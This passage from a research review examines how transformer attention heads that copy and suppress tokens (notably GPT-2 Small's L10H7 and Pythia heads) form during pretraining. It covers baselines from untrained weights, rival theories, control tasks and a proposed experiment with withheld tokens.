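Xu suggests that attending to the first token becomes useful only after earlier layers have mixed information between positions, but he did not test this. If he is right, sinks may be possible in the first two layers but never useful enough to be learned there. His finding concerns only sinks. For copying, the better-established constraint is that induction needs information from an earlier layer.

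### Matching a random network to an algorithm

Activation patching can also give misleading results on untrained networks if researchers have enough freedom in how they match activations to an algorithm's variables. To argue that a model implements an algorithm, researchers can find parts of its activations that correspond to the algorithm's variables, swap one of those parts between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The function that translates activations into variables is called an alignment map, and researchers often fit it to data.

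Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations. Their non-linear maps reached 100% agreement on the IOI task in randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. A sufficiently flexible map can do the computation itself, so the network needs to do little more than keep its inputs distinct.

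The problem does not arise with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for perfect agreement became simpler during training, so training does bring a model measurably closer to the algorithm.

Most of the evidence on copying and suppression avoids this problem because the researchers didn't fit a map. They replaced whole heads or used directions fixed in advance by the unembedding matrix. The main exception is the version of McDougall and colleagues' attention reconstruction that used fitted numbers for every token.

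### What chance could produce

L10H7 is very unlikely to have passed the diagonal tests by luck. If a head's OV weights are random and independent of the unembedding matrix, its output after attending to a token points in a random direction, so that token's own logit has no special place in the ranking. On average, only 10 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be among the ten that such a head suppresses most when it attends to them, compared with about 42,600 for L10H7.

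The tokens don't give independent results, because they all pass through the same weights, and a lucky head could suppress many at once. Even so, if the average share of tokens that pass is 0.02%, the probability that a given random head reaches 84.70% is at most

$$\frac{10/50{,}257}{0.847}\approx 0.00023,$$

or about 1 in 4,300. This is Markov's inequality, which holds however strongly the results depend on one another, and the true probability should be far lower. The same argument applies to the test of where L10H7 attends. Tests on a few dozen tokens leave more room for luck, especially when researchers pick the best of several hundred heads.

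Ablation results on real tasks are also hard to get by chance, because an untrained model can't do the tasks, so ablation has no performance to damage. It is less clear how much of a head's effect copy suppression would explain by chance, so untrained heads would be a useful baseline for L10H7's score.

Some measurements of untrained weights exist. Elhage and colleagues found balanced positive and negative eigenvalues in random OV tables. A copying score based on eigenvalues, like the one in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), should therefore be near zero before training, compared with 1 for an ideal copying head. Xu's measurement of L4H4 covers where the head attends. Neither shows what an untrained head writes for each token, and it's unclear whether anyone has published that for copying or suppression. Pythia's untrained weights are public and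 the calculation needs only matrix multiplication, so comparing heads before and after training would take little compute.

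## What do the findings show about why pretraining builds these heads?

GPT-2 Small learned only from next-token prediction, and its head L10H7 suppresses most of the tokens in the vocabulary. The model's predictions get slightly worse without it. It's tempting to conclude that pretraining built the head because suppressing copied tokens lowers the loss. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

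1. GPT-2 Small had no training other than next-token prediction.
2. L10H7 suppresses whichever token it attends to.
3. The model's loss is lower with L10H7 than without it.
4. Pretraining therefore produced L10H7 because suppression lowers the loss.

### From a useful head to its origin

Step 1 is true, but it doesn't show that the training objective is the cause, because GPT-2 Small's architecture, its use of dropout in training, and its use of the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens could also contribute. Step 2 is true of most tokens, with function words as the main exceptions.

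Step 3 is true on average. When McDougall and colleagues replaced L10H7's direct effect with its mean, the loss on web text rose by about 0.010 from roughly 3.03, or a third of one percent. But the head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, and many late heads in GPT-2 Small have similarly mixed effects. Most of those in the last three layers worsen more than a quarter of predictions, and L8H10 and L9H5 worsen most predictions while still helping on average.

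Ablation also compares the finished model with a copy of itself in which the head is disabled. If L10H7 had never formed, the other weights would have developed differently, and the loss might have been just as low. The 0.010 difference in loss therefore measures how much the finished model depends on the head. Forming the head may have lowered the loss by more or less than that.

The inference to step 4 looks safer for neural networks than for an animal's organs, because gradient descent changes weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. But each update depends on the model and the text at that moment. The updates that first turned L10H7 into a suppressing head may have lowered the loss for a reason that no longer applies, or the head may have been a by-product of changes that lowered it in some other way. McDougall's group warn that a head may form for one reason but mainly serve another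 purpose in the finished model. They suggest, for example, that L10H7 may have begun to suppress related words only after it formed.

A head can change a lot after it forms. *Copying Before Suppression* reports that Pythia-410M's main suppressing head gave the second mention of the repeated name 0.722 of its attention at the first measured checkpoint after the model's low point, but only 0.336 by the end of training. Over the same period, the part of the head's output that lowers the name's logit grew more than eightfold. The head's final weights are therefore a poor guide to how it worked when it first became active.

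A head's benefit on one task can also make its purpose seem narrower than it is. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses a proposal that certain heads help models answer factually by suppressing false statements in the prompt. It hypothesizes that these heads suppress copying in general, including the copying of true statements, and cites L10H7's behaviour as a sign of this broader role. If that is right, the gain in accuracy is a side effect of suppressing copying.

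Researchers can only settle why pretraining builds these heads by intervening during training. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat interventions on how mechanisms form separately from tests of finished circuits. Researchers have intervened on how copying heads form, but have hardly done so for suppressing heads.

### Rival explanations of copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why these heads form, which they call speculative.

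One is that the heads correct overconfidence. Suppose a model gives a copied token probability $q$, and the token turns out to be correct a share $r$ of the time. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the token's logit is

$$q-r,$$

so gradient descent lowers the logit whenever the model predicts the token more often than it is right. McDougall's group emphasise near-certain predictions, where a higher logit gains little if the token is right and costs a lot if it is wrong.

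L10H7 tends to spread probability over more tokens, which fits this theory, but the researchers note that this may be incidental. The Pythia results fit poorly with the theory's emphasis on near-certainty. Just before Pythia-160M's suppressing head became active, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%. That is still too high for a name that is always wrong in these prompts, so copying could have needed correction even though the model was far from certain. However, other kinds of text may have mattered more to the head's formation.

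Even if the model was overconfident, this theory doesn't explain why a separate suppressing head forms, since the same gradient also acts on the copying heads and could make them copy less. A separate head might do better because a head in a later layer can respond to the combined prediction of several copying heads, whereas heads in the same layer can't read one another's outputs. Nobody seems to have tested this. The suppressing head in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* forms without access to the copying head's output, so responding to an earlier prediction can't be the only reason such heads form.

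Another theory is that suppression develops in response to naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again after appearing once, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily, which would give later heads something useful to suppress. If so, suppression should form together with copying or after it, and in Pythia's naming task it forms after. Transplants of finished suppressing heads also support this theory, because they show that suppression would have helped on this task before the model had learned to suppress. The theory also predicts that the same transplant would do little before copying had developed, but no one seems to have tried that.

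The order could also have come from the data. If text contains more repeats where copying helps than repeats where it misleads, the gradient towards copying would be stronger from the start, and suppression could develop later without depending on copying. Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying comes first or tell these two possibilities apart. They say this would require changing the data, or changing how copying develops during training, and then measuring the effect on suppression. Şahin and colleagues held copying back throughout training in their Hapax experiments, but didn't check for heads that suppress what earlier layers predict.

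Embedding and unembedding tokens with the same matrix makes a model tend to repeat the current token, and McDougall's remaining theory is that suppressing heads form to cancel this tendency. McDougall's group found the strongest suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, which all share the matrix. But in the love and war example, L10H7 suppresses a word from earlier in the sentence, not the current one. For the theory to hold, the head would have to attend to its own position at first and broaden its role later, which researchers could check in early checkpoints.

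Pythia has suppressing heads even though it was trained without dropout or shared embeddings, so neither is necessary. Dropout could plausibly contribute, since it may lead a model to learn spare copying heads, and the model may then copy too much when all of them are active. McDougall and colleagues found weaker suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, so dropout or shared embeddings might still strengthen these heads. The comparison can't separate their effects, because the two models differ in both respects and in their training data.

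L10H7 largely doesn't suppress function words, but this exception doesn't help us choose between the three theories because all of them predict it, as McDougall and colleagues point out. Function words have shorter unembedding vectors, so the model may be less likely to predict them overconfidently, and shared embeddings boost them less. Seeing "of" once is also little help in predicting whether it will appear again, so copying it naively wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

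More than one of these explanations could be true. For personal names, the evidence from Pythia favours the explanation that suppression forms in response to copying. However, only the order of events and the transplants support this explanation, and neither shows that copying caused suppression to form.

### Why a general rule may be easier to learn

Knowing why suppression is useful wouldn't explain why L10H7 suppresses so much of the vocabulary. The head lowers the loss by 0.010, which averages about 0.0000002 for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and common tokens probably account for most of the total. A head that ignored the rarest half of the vocabulary would lower the loss almost as much.

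Rare tokens may come along because tokens share weights. Take a simplified copying head whose OV matrix $W$ starts at zero, in a model that embeds and unembeds each token $s$ with the same vector $e_s$ of length 1. When the head attends to $s$, it changes that token's logit by $e_sWe_s^{\top}$. Suppose that raising this number is equally useful every time $s$ occurs, and that $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the text. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the matrix by

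$$\Delta W=\eta\sum_s p_s\,e_s^{\top}e_s,$$

which changes the copying strength of any token $t$ by

$$e_t\,\Delta W\,e_t^{\top}=\eta\Bigl[p_t+\sum_{s\ne t}p_s\,(e_s\cdot e_t)^2\Bigr].$$

The term $p_t$ comes from the token's own occurrences, and the sum comes from all the other tokens. The sum can't be negative because the products are squared, so learning to copy one token never makes the head worse at copying another and usually makes it slightly better. The same is true of suppression when the sign of the step is reversed.

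If the vectors point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, each squared product averages $1/d$. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a token that makes up one in 50,000 tokens of text would get about 65 times as much copying strength from other tokens as from its own occurrences. If all the vectors were at right angles, the sum would vanish and the model would have to learn each token's entry separately, as in the proof by Kawata and colleagues.

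This calculation leaves out where the head attends, the narrow space it writes through, and everything that happens after one step. It also predicts an uneven rule, in which a word that makes up 3% of the text gets about 24 times the copying strength of the rare token. Contrary to this prediction, L10H7 suppresses some of the most common words least, so its rule can't come from weight sharing alone. Training must have treated those words differently, perhaps because suppressing them is less useful.

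Li and Webb (2026) ran the closest experimental test of when training favors a shared rule, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on prompts such as "Adobe Beijing Beijing love war". The first three tokens follow an ABA or ABB pattern, and the model must complete the last two tokens to match. In this example the pattern is ABB, so the right answer is "war".

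To test whether a model represented the rule separately from the tokens, the researchers averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this makes the model give the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means one representation of the rule works for many different tokens.

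With two rules, the flip rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% for 100 tokens and close to 100% for 500 or more, measured when each model first reached 95% accuracy. With ten rules, the flip rate for 100 tokens was 95%. The models with small vocabularies had evidently found another way to solve the task. After much longer training, their flip rates also rose sharply. This happened without weight decay, so the switch didn't require explicit pressure towards small weights.

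Li and Webb also gave tokens fixed roles. In the most extreme version, half the tokens were always A in training and half were always B, so the third token alone revealed the rule. When they swapped the roles at test time, models with a 100-token vocabulary failed, but models with larger vocabularies still gave the right answers, even though memorised associations would have worked throughout training. This is good evidence that gradient descent can favour a shared rule when the alternative is memorising many associations.

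It's less clear whether what matters is the number of associations or the scarcity of examples for each. In 5 million prompts with four different tokens each, a token appears about 200,000 times if the vocabulary has 100 tokens, but only 2,000 times if it has 10,000. Both should favour a shared rule in natural text, where the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. But words in natural text also have typical roles, and Li and Webb's flip rate fell from 98% to near zero as the share of tokens with fixed roles rose from none to all.

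A second task is closer to induction. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall", the word that followed "Bob" earlier. Li and Webb again tested for a representation that works across tokens, this time one that encodes which words belong together. The flip rate was 100% when any token could fill either role and 44% when each token was always a name or always an attribute. On both tasks, networks without attention reached 100% under favourable conditions, though on the ABA and ABB task they took about twice as long as transformers to reach full accuracy. The advantage of a shared rule therefore isn't unique to attention heads.

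These models were trained only on prompts that required the rule, whereas a language model's training text mixes such patterns with other text. The experiments also didn't involve suppression, and no one seems to have tested whether L10H7's generality comes from shared weights.

### From moving tokens to abstract rules

If next-token training can produce a general copying rule, perhaps it can also produce general rules for reasoning. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such rules in Llama3-70B. Each prompt gave two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third that lacked its last token. The tokens were random, so associations between particular words couldn't supply the answer. The model was right 95% of the time.

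Yang's group describe three kinds of attention head:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens in each example and record whether the last one plays the role of A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use these records to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

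To separate roles from tokens, the researchers compared prompts whose examples ended in the same token but followed different rules. Inserting activations from one prompt into the other changed the model's preference as the account predicts. When they removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only once almost all the heads were gone.

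This is good evidence that a large model can apply a simple rule to arbitrary tokens, but it doesn't show that abstract reasoning develops from ordinary induction heads. The scores for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.13 with the standard prefix-matching score, compared with 0.82 for a measure of how much a head contributes to function vectors, which are activations that represent the task shown by a prompt's examples. The last step copies a token, so copying may be part of a more abstract procedure, but finding a copying head is not evidence for the rest of that procedure.

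The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also fall short of the strict relabelling test, because their outputs still carried some information about which tokens were in the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the roles aren't perfectly abstract, and suggest that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

The patching and ablation experiments used 20 prompts each, and the study covers only two rules in one fully trained model. Yang's group do not specify whether it was the base model or the instruction-tuned version, so the results can't establish what pretraining alone produced. Li and Webb reproduced only part of the mechanism. Their models developed symbol abstraction heads, but then applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the last two tokens until the output layer could read the correct one. A model can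 evidently solve this task without the full set of heads found in Llama3-70B. Neither study supports extending the findings from completing ABA patterns to reasoning in general.

### Larger models and later training

It's reasonable to expect copying heads in today's largest models, because their training text also contains repetition and researchers have found such heads in every family of base models discussed here. This is still an inference for most of these models, since only the companies that built them can examine their weights.

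There is less reason to expect a dedicated suppressing head like L10H7. Individual heads suppressed tokens much more weakly in the Llama-2 models that McDougall and colleagues tested, and in Pythia even the combined effect on names shrank as the models grew. The evidence doesn't show whether this trend away from a single strong suppressing head continues beyond these sizes. Larger models may limit copying in some other way, or copy more selectively in the first place.

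Although pretraining is enough to produce these heads, later training may change them. Fine-tuning on names could strengthen or disable GPT-2 Small's copying heads, depending on the text. The evidence for instruction tuning is only indirect, and there is no comparable measurement of copying or suppressing heads before and after reinforcement learning. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the change from statistical solutions to general rules would unfold in large models that go through later training.

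## Which experiments would separate a learned rule from text statistics?

An attention head can appear to follow a general rule when it doesn't, for two reasons. The measurement may be faulty, for instance because researchers picked the best of several hundred heads and then tested it on the same prompts they had used to pick it. Or the measurement may be sound, but the head has learned thousands of separate facts about tokens that together resemble a rule. Ordinary controls work well against faulty measurement but are much weaker at ruling out separate facts, because a head that has learned to copy "Adobe" and a head that copies everything behave identically on "Adobe".

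### What token counts already predict

The simplest rival explanation is that a model repeats frequencies from its training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how far such frequencies go. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and each of Nguyen's rules predicts the next token by counting runs in the training text. If $\alpha$ is a pattern made from the context, the rule gives token $t$ the probability

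$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#\{\alpha\,t\}}{\#\{\alpha\,*\}},$$

where $\#$ counts matches and $*$ stands for any single token. Given "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those three tokens. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third uses the pattern "the * dog", which pools "the brown dog" with "the furry dog".

With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules. For each context, Nguyen chose the rule whose prediction came closest to the transformer's. That rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely next token up to 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

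Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that counts explain 79% of what the model does. He calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to predict which rule will fit. The rules also leave out in-context learning, since none of them predicts whatever followed the current token earlier in the text.

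Nguyen also trained five models that differed only in the order of their data. When the five agreed closely, one of the count-based rules usually fitted well, even when the context was rare. So a result that holds across training runs doesn't depend on one particular run, but it could still be a statistic of the text.

Tests of copying are most useful where counts and the proposed rule predict different tokens. Both predict "Obama" after "Barack Obama … Barack", so that example can't separate them. The rule also predicts "Beijing" after "Adobe Beijing … Adobe", where counts give it almost no support. The standard example of copy suppression, "All's fair in love and war", has the same problem as the Obama example. It is a stock phrase, so counts would favour "war" over "love" without any suppressing head. A better test would use contexts in which counts favour the token that the head suppresses.

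Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked inside Pythia and GPT-2 models for the weights behind the crudest such prediction, the next token given only the current one. They froze each model and trained a mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 for every weight outside the embeddings, unembedding and normalisation. The training loss was

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\bigl(P(x),\,\text{masked model}(x)\bigr)+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|},$$

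where $P$ is the bigram distribution and the $\lambda$ term penalises keeping many weights. During training the mask's entries move towards 0 or 1, which leaves a small subnetwork with everything else set to zero.

In every model, the subnetwork's surprisal (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) had a correlation above 0.95 with the surprisal of true bigram predictions. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. Most of the subnetwork's weights were in MLP blocks, especially the first, and only 6.3% were in the query and key weights, which determine which tokens the heads attend to. Memorised pairs and copying therefore seem to rely on largely different parts of the model, although the first MLP block still affects the residual stream that copying heads read.

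The search for masks can itself produce part of such a result. In untrained models, the masks also concentrated in the first MLP block, and they reached high correlations when Chang and Bergen inserted trained embeddings and unembeddings. Correlations were lower without those trained components, and removing the subnetworks from trained models badly damaged performance, so the search probably did find something that formed during training.

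Chang and Bergen also note that ablating a component of any circuit shows whether the model needs it, but not whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. To test whether it is enough, they suggest adding the component to a minimal circuit whose behaviour is already understood. One could start with a bigram subnetwork, which can't copy, and add a previous-token head and an induction head. If the three together complete "Adobe Beijing … Adobe" with "Beijing", the two heads are enough to add copying. If they don't, the usual account of induction is incomplete. The same test could be run on L10H7, using contexts in which the bigram subnetwork predicts a word that has already occurred.

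### Control tasks

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's internal vectors. A probe can score well because the vectors contain the property or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate the difference. They gave each distinct word a random one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then computed

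$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

On vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the second can also memorise most of the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units left its accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and raised its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags, from 4.5 to 16.6 points.

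*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case that doesn't fit this reasoning. Its method, which uses a prompt to obtain the property, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe, since the model's representations may already hold what the random task requires.

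Hewitt and Liang's control task applies only partly to circuits. It separates learning a regularity from memorising individual words, which is also the issue with copying heads. But a probe memorises while the researcher trains it, whereas a head would have memorised during pretraining, and no control task run on the finished model can undo that.

A control task can still test the researcher's search. One such control would give each token a random partner and count how often attending to a token puts its partner among the ten tokens a head suppresses most. This control is too easy, because random partners would hardly ever be among those ten, whichever head we tested.

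*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design stricter controls for probes. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

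For names, the equivalent is to pair each name with another of similar frequency. A head that lowers the logit of every name after reading any name would pass a test that measures only whether the attended name's logit falls. But it would lower the partner's logit just as much, so its selectivity would be zero. For fitted searches such as Chang and Bergen's masks, researchers could train the same kind of mask to reproduce a scrambled bigram table. This would show how well a mask can reproduce statistics the model never learned.

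### Models that cannot store facts about tokens

The lexinvariant models that Huang and colleagues built remove token-specific knowledge during training instead of testing for it afterwards. The random token vectors $E(x)$ change with every training sequence, and the output layer uses them too. Relabelling the tokens before drawing the vectors gives the same distribution of vectors, so averaged over draws,

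$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[T(E(x_1),\dots,E(x_n))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[T(E(p(x_1)),\dots,E(p(x_n)))\bigr]$$

for any permutation $p$, where $T$ is the rest of the transformer. The model can still learn how tokens tend to recur.

Huang and colleagues tested these models on a lookup task close to induction. The prompt lists pairs of random symbols, such as "A → 2, C → 4", then repeats the first symbol of one pair. The model must supply the second symbol of that pair.

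| Training text | Vocabulary | Ordinary model | Lexinvariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Characters | 48.5% | 91.8% |
| The Pile | 32,000 tokens | 21.5% | 92.1% |
| Wikipedia | 32,000 tokens | 8.8% | 59.4% |
| GitHub code | 32,000 tokens | 4.3% | 80.2% |

Next-token training on natural text can therefore produce matching and copying that don't depend on which tokens are involved. The models had 150 million parameters and saw about 8 billion tokens, so the low scores of the ordinary versions may partly reflect short training. More importantly, the random vectors forced the lexinvariant models to treat tokens alike. An ordinary model can memorise patterns for particular tokens instead, and these results don't show whether it will do that or learn a general rule.

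The lexinvariant models also learned more than copying. Given English text in a substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, a probe could recover the key from their internal vectors with an average precision of 99.6%. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal model of this kind approaches the true next-token probabilities once the context is long enough. To get the average error below $\epsilon$, the number of tokens it needs is at most about

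$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^4}$$

times some logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the vocabulary size. That fits the slower progress of the models with the larger vocabulary.

"Lexinvariant Language Models" analyzes the models' behavior, not individual heads, but their heads would be a useful baseline for L10H7. A copying head in a lexinvariant model can't contain separate entries for separate tokens. Its OV table would still be uneven, because the head writes through a low-dimensional space and some random vectors pass through it better than others. If L10H7's diagonal were no more uneven than that, its unevenness would be weak evidence of token-specific learning. Looking for suppressing heads in lexinvariant models would also be informative, because L10H7 spares function words, and a lexinvariant model has to work out from the context which tokens those are.

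### Choosing heads, replacements and connections

Selecting heads and testing them on the same prompts favours heads that did well by luck. To avoid this, *Copying Before Suppression* chose its copying heads on one set of prompts and tested them on others.

The study also checked whether the correct name gained only because the repeated one fell. It used the margin

$$\ell(\text{correct})-\max\{\ell(\text{repeated}),\,\ell(\text{unrelated})\},$$

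where $\ell$ is a logit and the unrelated name doesn't appear in the prompt. Replacing the copying heads raised this margin in all four models, but under the stricter analysis the gain was distinguishable from zero only in the public Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It is thus well established that these heads favour the repeated name over the correct one, and less so that removing them helps the correct name against every rival.

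A replacement state taken from a single prompt carries that prompt's content, which is why experiments average states across prompts. Another check is to replace the state with noise. At the repeated name's second mention in Pythia-160M, a random vector of the same length had almost the same effect as a state from a matching prompt, both at the low point of the dip (0.920 logits against 0.953) and at the end of training (−4.126 against −4.123). The effect evidently came from destroying the original state, and the content of the replacement hardly mattered.

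Comparisons between circuits also depend on the level of detail at which researchers test them. Many studies keep a component's entire output if the circuit uses any part of it, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. When they tested the connections shared by all their frequency conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level than edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a circuit look nearly complete when it is missing most of what it needs. Transfer tests, which check whether connections found for one kind of token work for another, are informative only at the edge level.

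They also swapped internal states between prompts with common and rare words. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the swap worked best late in the network (for example, at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B), when the state may already contain the answer. A swap that late can show that the model represents answers in a common format, but not that it computed them in the same way.

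### Testing the method on a known circuit

A failure to find a difference means little if the method couldn't have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues addressed this by training small models on two rules and confirming that their procedure told them apart. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, offer a more general resource, a set of 86 small transformers whose circuits are known because training forced each model to use a particular algorithm. (This is a different Gupta from the one who studied suppression in larger Pythia models.)

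Their training method assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the transformer. It runs both on one input, replaces a step's value in both with that step's value from another input, and penalises the transformer if its output differs from the algorithm's. Parts with no assigned step could still help compute the answer, so the researchers also replaced those parts' activations and penalised the transformer if its answer changed. They trained the 16 main models until both tests reached 100%.

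On those 16 models, ACDC, the search method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, clearly outperformed an older method that learns a mask over components. A method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did poorly in its basic form and much better in a refined one. So the benchmark can help identify unreliable search methods, at least in models this small.

One of the InterpBench models performs a simplified version of IOI. A duplicate-token head finds the repeated name, an S-inhibition head passes it on, and a name mover raises every name except the inhibited one. Each step occupies a whole layer, so researchers can't use the model to test whether a method finds the right head within a layer. The model also has no head like L10H7 that directly lowers what earlier layers predict. For this question, the most useful addition would be a pair of models with identical attention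 patterns, where one copies every token with equal strength and the other has a separate, unequal entry for each token. A test would have to distinguish these two models before it could answer the question for a real one.

### Which controls exist for each kind of head

In this table, "not checked" leaves open whether anyone has run the control.

| Control | Rival explanation it addresses | Copying | Suppression |
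|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | The architecture or the measurement gives the same result | Partly: Elhage and colleagues for average OV scores, Xu for one head's attention | Not checked |
| Predictions from n-gram counts | The model repeats frequencies from its training text | Not checked for single heads, though random strings do a similar job | Not checked |
| Random tokens | Associations between particular words | Yes: Olsson and colleagues, among others | Yes: McDougall and colleagues |
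| Frequency-matched tokens | Common and rare tokens use different circuits | Yes: Bayat Makou and colleagues | Not checked |
| Separate prompts for choosing and testing heads | The chosen heads were lucky | Yes: *Copying Before Suppression* | Partly: the same study chose heads in finished models and tested their weights at an earlier checkpoint |
| Averaged replacements | The replacement brings in content of its own | Yes: the same study | Yes: the same study, and McDougall and colleagues |
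| Several seeds | One run's starting weights or data order | Yes: Aoyama, Şahin, Wang and Murfet, and their colleagues | Partly: two GPT-2 runs |
| Edge-level evaluation with transfer | A noisy search makes one mechanism look like several | Yes: Bayat Makou and colleagues | Not checked |
| Known circuits | The method can't detect real differences | Yes: a task with two rules | Only S-inhibition, in InterpBench; otherwise not checked |
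| Retraining on altered text, with random alterations for comparison | Some other feature of the text, or less training | Yes: Şahin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | A side result of Hapax; otherwise not checked |

Even ticks in all of the first nine rows wouldn't rule out separate learning for each token, because the model could have learned a separate entry for every common token during training. Only retraining can remove that possibility for some tokens while keeping it for others.

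### A proposed experiment: tokens that never repeat

In a proposed experiment that has no results yet, researchers would choose some tokens at random and edit the training text so that none of them occurs twice in one context. The model could still learn what these tokens mean and when to predict them. If its attention heads nevertheless copy and suppress these tokens like any others, the heads must have learned to do so from other tokens.

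A model the size of Pythia-160M, trained on the Pile for 10,000 steps, would be a sensible choice. Both kinds of head form in such a model by then, whereas suppression stayed weak in the two smaller models that Dahiya and Blondin trained. Researchers would draw two sets of 500 whole words with matching frequencies. In five runs, words in the first set would never repeat, while words in the second would repeat as usual. Five more runs would swap the sets, so that each word serves as its own comparison. Each run would have its own starting weights and data order. At 21 billion tokens each, the ten runs would use 210 billion tokens, fewer than were used to train a single Pythia model.

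If "Adobe" is a withheld token and occurs three times in a context, the researchers keep one mention and replace the other two with two different words of similar frequency. These replacements make the text less natural, so the comparison set needs the same number of substitutions. In that set, however, every mention of a word in a context gets the same substitute, so "Lisbon … Lisbon" becomes "Geneva … Geneva" and the repetition remains.

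Editing alone would penalise copying a withheld token, as Hapax training did for every token, and the model could learn to suppress it for that reason. The remedy is to stop counting a withheld token as a candidate once it has appeared. If $S_k$ is the set of withheld tokens seen before place $k$, the loss there becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{w_k}}}{\sum_{v\notin S_k}e^{z_v}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $w_k$ is the actual next token. The logit of "Adobe" no longer affects the loss after its first mention, so training neither rewards nor penalises copying it.

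To measure the outcome, researchers would find the copying and suppressing heads with words from neither set. For each test word $t$ they would then compute $d_t$, the word's diagonal entry in a head's OV table minus the average of the other entries in its row, and compare the sets with

$$\rho=\frac{\text{average } d_t \text{ for withheld words}}{\text{average } d_t \text{ for comparison words}}.$$

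Researchers would do the same for the QK tables, since a withheld word might fail as the A or the B of "A B … A". Using the word as A tests whether the head can match it with its earlier copy, while using it as B tests whether the head can write it. They would then run tests on real prompts. In the suppression tests, the head needs a prediction to respond to, and a model that can't copy a withheld word may not supply one. In that case, researchers could add the word's unembedding vector to the residual stream just before the suppressing head.

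The main confound is that similar words have similar vectors. Even if the head learns each word from its own repeats, withholding "prisons" won't prevent it from learning something about "prisons" from "prison". The one-step calculation for a simplified copying head shows how large this effect could be. A comparison word with frequency $p_t$ gains copying strength from its own repeats and from overlap with other words, while a withheld word gains only from the overlap. With random vectors in 768 dimensions, that gives

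$$\rho\approx\frac{1/768}{p_t+1/768},$$

which is 98% for a word that makes up one in 50,000 tokens, 93% for one in 10,000 and 57% for one in 1,000. A high $\rho$ for rare words would therefore prove very little. The sets need to include fairly common words, and the analysis should look at how $\rho$ varies.

| | One shared rule | Separate learning for each token | Carry-over between similar tokens |
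|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ for rare words | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| $\rho$ for common words | Near 1 | Near 0 | Clearly lower |
| Words with no close relatives | Same as others | Same as others | Weaker than others |

To check the last row, researchers could withhold whole families of words together, such as "prison", "prisons" and "Prison", so that no member follows another. A stricter version would also give the withheld words fixed random vectors, so that no word is more similar to them than chance allows. If the strength still carried over equally to all of them, that would largely settle the question, because a head whose shared weights make it treat every token alike is applying one rule, however it came to do so.

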